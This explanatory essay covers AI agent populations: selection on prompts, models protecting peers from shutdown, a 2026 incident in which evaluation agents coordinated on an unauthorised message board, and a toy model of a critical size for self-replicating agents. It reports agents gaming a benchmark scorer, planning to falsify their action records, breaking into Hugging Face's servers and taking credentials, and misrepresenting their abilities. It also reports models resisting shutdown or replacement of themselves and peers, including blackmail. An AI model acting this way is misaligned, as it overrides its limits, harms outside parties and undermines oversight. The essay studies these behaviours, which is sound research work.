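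In the two market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged it 1 unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gave that to a replacement. In the control condition, agents neither earned nor paid anything, and the software replaced two at random in each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

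| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Under the charge for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts led to shorter answers lasted longer, but those answers left out most of the working and were usually wrong. Accuracy collapsed because accurate answers tended to be longer, not because the market rewarded wrong ones. Falsehood was similarly correlated with success in *Moloch's Bargain*.

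The agents could not have planned any of this, because Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The prompt was the replicator. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

In the control condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market that punished mistakes. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance, or Claude may tend to rewrite prompts in ways that produce longer and better answers. Selection clearly caused the fall in accuracy under the charge for tokens, since accuracy rose in the control. A bias of this size in the donor game could account for much of the rising generosity among Claude agents.

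Agents can also change their instructions without any selection between agents. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

### Protecting other models

In 2026, researchers led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song reported that models sometimes acted to save other AI models from shutdown. The models' prompts did not mention doing so, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* uses three stages to group such behaviour with earlier findings that models resisted changes to their own preferences, or turned to blackmail and espionage when threatened with replacement. The stages are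 a way of organising the findings and don't show that one kind of behaviour leads to the next.

Protecting a similar system at some risk to oneself looks like kin selection. Hamilton's rule favours helping when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Suppose a model runs a 20% risk of deletion to save an exact copy that would otherwise certainly be deleted. Relatedness is 1, the benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.2, so the rule favours helping. If the other model comes from a different company and is no more likely than average to carry the same tendency, relatedness is 0 and the rule never favours helping.

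Kin selection predicts that models would protect copies of themselves and ignore unrelated models. If models are instead imitating human loyalty, they should protect any system that the prompt presents as a colleague or friend. Researchers could test this by telling the same model in some trials that the system at risk is its own copy and in others that it is a competitor's product.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that Hamilton's rule describes the outcome of selection over many generations, and language models have no such history. Their makers choose which models to develop further, and have good reason to remove a tendency to interfere with shutdown. The tendency more likely comes from human text, which contains many stories in which protecting a companion is admirable. A model might also protect another because it needs the other's help to finish a task.

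Kin selection could still begin if a protected model stayed in use longer and its makers trained successors on its output. The tendency to protect could then pass to those successors and become more common.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between AI agents happened in July 2026, during an evaluation at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

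OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent had to break into test software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve data as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but the agents found they could leave messages in an internal system they all used. On the evening of July 8, one agent posted a request for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

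The agents soon found a general way to work out the required data without solving the tasks. They didn't submit the data, because they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the tests, would also check how they had obtained it. According to METR, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

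In one of these projects, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find records that would reveal how the scorer worked. They gained access to the company's servers on July 11, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. The agents obtained private records and credentials. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after most had stopped running.

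### What the agents were after

METR used AI agents to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
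| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Its staff did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Still, the motives fit Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, because access to Hugging Face was useful only for passing the test.

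They also understood that the attack was outside their task. Many wrote this in their reasoning, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part, and another continued but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess this claim, but thought that OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity requests would probably have blocked many of the actions.

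### Why the agents helped each other

The agents' posts on the message board were a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose an agent uses 1% of its budget to write up a discovery that saves 100 others 1% each. The group gains far more than it loses, but the agent that posted the message gains nothing from it. A self-interested agent would read the board and never post, which economists call free-riding.

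METR looked at how the agents divided their efforts and did not notice free-riding, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own task, and a few did only such work. Most shared their discoveries freely. Agents rarely made explicit trades, in which one helped another in return for the same kind of help, so direct reciprocity explains little of the cooperation.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own task to learn something for the others. The agents in charge of these experiments usually recruited agents that had little of their budget left or believed that they could no longer pass. One volunteer wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such an experiment could look worthwhile. For example, if a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of raising the chances of 300 others by one percentage point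 each, the group on average gives up 0.02 passes and gains 0.3.

The experiment is still a loss for the volunteer itself, so these agents gave some weight to other agents' success. That weight was limited, because the agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting when it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the information.

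About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kin selection seems a poor explanation for why they helped each other. Almost every agent on the board was a copy of the same model, so identity could not determine whom an agent chose to help. Agents with the same task formed teams, which suggests that a shared problem mattered more. Helping also did not lead to more copies of the helper. OpenAI had decided how many agents to launch, and afterwards it took the research model out of use.

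The conditions also made cooperation easy. An agent that passed a task took nothing away from the others, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. The agents were more like the hiders in hide-and-seek, who shared a reward, than players in a prisoner's dilemma. One of OpenAI's researchers told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training, the example of human teamwork and the shared obstacle could each have contributed, and METR's evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

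Their cooperation sometimes failed. Agents disagreed about who was in charge of shared files, and some overwrote each other's work. To prevent conflicts, they assigned owners to projects and let others veto risky steps, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. Reciprocity also requires reliable identification, though here the agents used it to authorise instructions.

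METR could not establish how this behaviour arose. Its investigation did not cover the models' training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If agents that used them passed more often, training could have reinforced the habit, but METR did not investigate whether this happened. The runs it studied were evaluations, so a pass was not necessarily a reward that changed the model.

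METR did not assess whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, and its investigators could not run new tests on the research model. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, probably because of an outside process, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have deceived the scorer. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they suspect that its summaries made the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

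### A critical population size

The agents in the incident could not add to the number OpenAI had launched. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask what would happen if cooperating agents could increase their own number, for example by breaking into computers and starting more agents there. They model growth but not natural selection, since the mix of agents stays fixed.

Suppose a population of agents loses a share μ of its members in each period, because they run out of computing power or someone shuts them down. A successful attempt to expand adds κ new agents per existing agent. If agents work independently and each succeeds with probability *q*, the population's growth rate per period is κ*q* − μ, so it grows only if *q* is above μ/κ. Population size doesn't affect this condition, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to it.

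Now suppose that the *N* agents pool their work in one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

where τ is the length of a period. If larger groups are more likely to succeed, a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, although no agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than goldfish kept alone.

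To estimate *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of sequences, so each further gain in the chance of success requires much more work. They assume that the amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents, which gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate that testers measured in a group of size *N*₀, and β measures how much a group benefits from being larger. The population breaks even when *p*(*N*) equals μ/κ, which happens at

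N* = N₀ [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory finds that a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20%, and β is 0.035. Because β is so small, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

A break-even rate of 20% could mean, for example, that the population loses 10% of its agents in each period and grows by half with each success (μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5).

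| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 or 100 of these agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that it could never spread.

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that it predicts the size at which real agents would start to spread. The model's critical size is extremely sensitive to numbers nobody has measured. If β were 0.07 instead of 0.035, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 86, and if β were 0.0175, it would rise to about 13,400. Stronger defences would also raise it. If defenders doubled the losses to 20% per period, the break-even rate would rise to 40% and the critical size to about 1.7 million.

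The threshold also depends on how the number of agents added by each success changes with population size. In the model, each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, as though one discovery let every member start new agents. If a success instead yielded a fixed number of computers, the gain per agent would shrink as the population grew, and large populations would stop growing. The model also assumes that computers to break into never become scarce and that a larger population is no easier to detect. The last assumption looks doubtful, because in July the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared system and prompted a security investigation even before the main message board existed.

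The assumption that larger groups achieve more has better support. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. The agents on OpenAI's message board also reached some goals that METR thought a single agent of similar ability could not have reached. Neither result measures how well agents can increase their own numbers.

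Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers measure this in controlled environments, increase the number of agents gradually and repeat the measurements for each new model. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.
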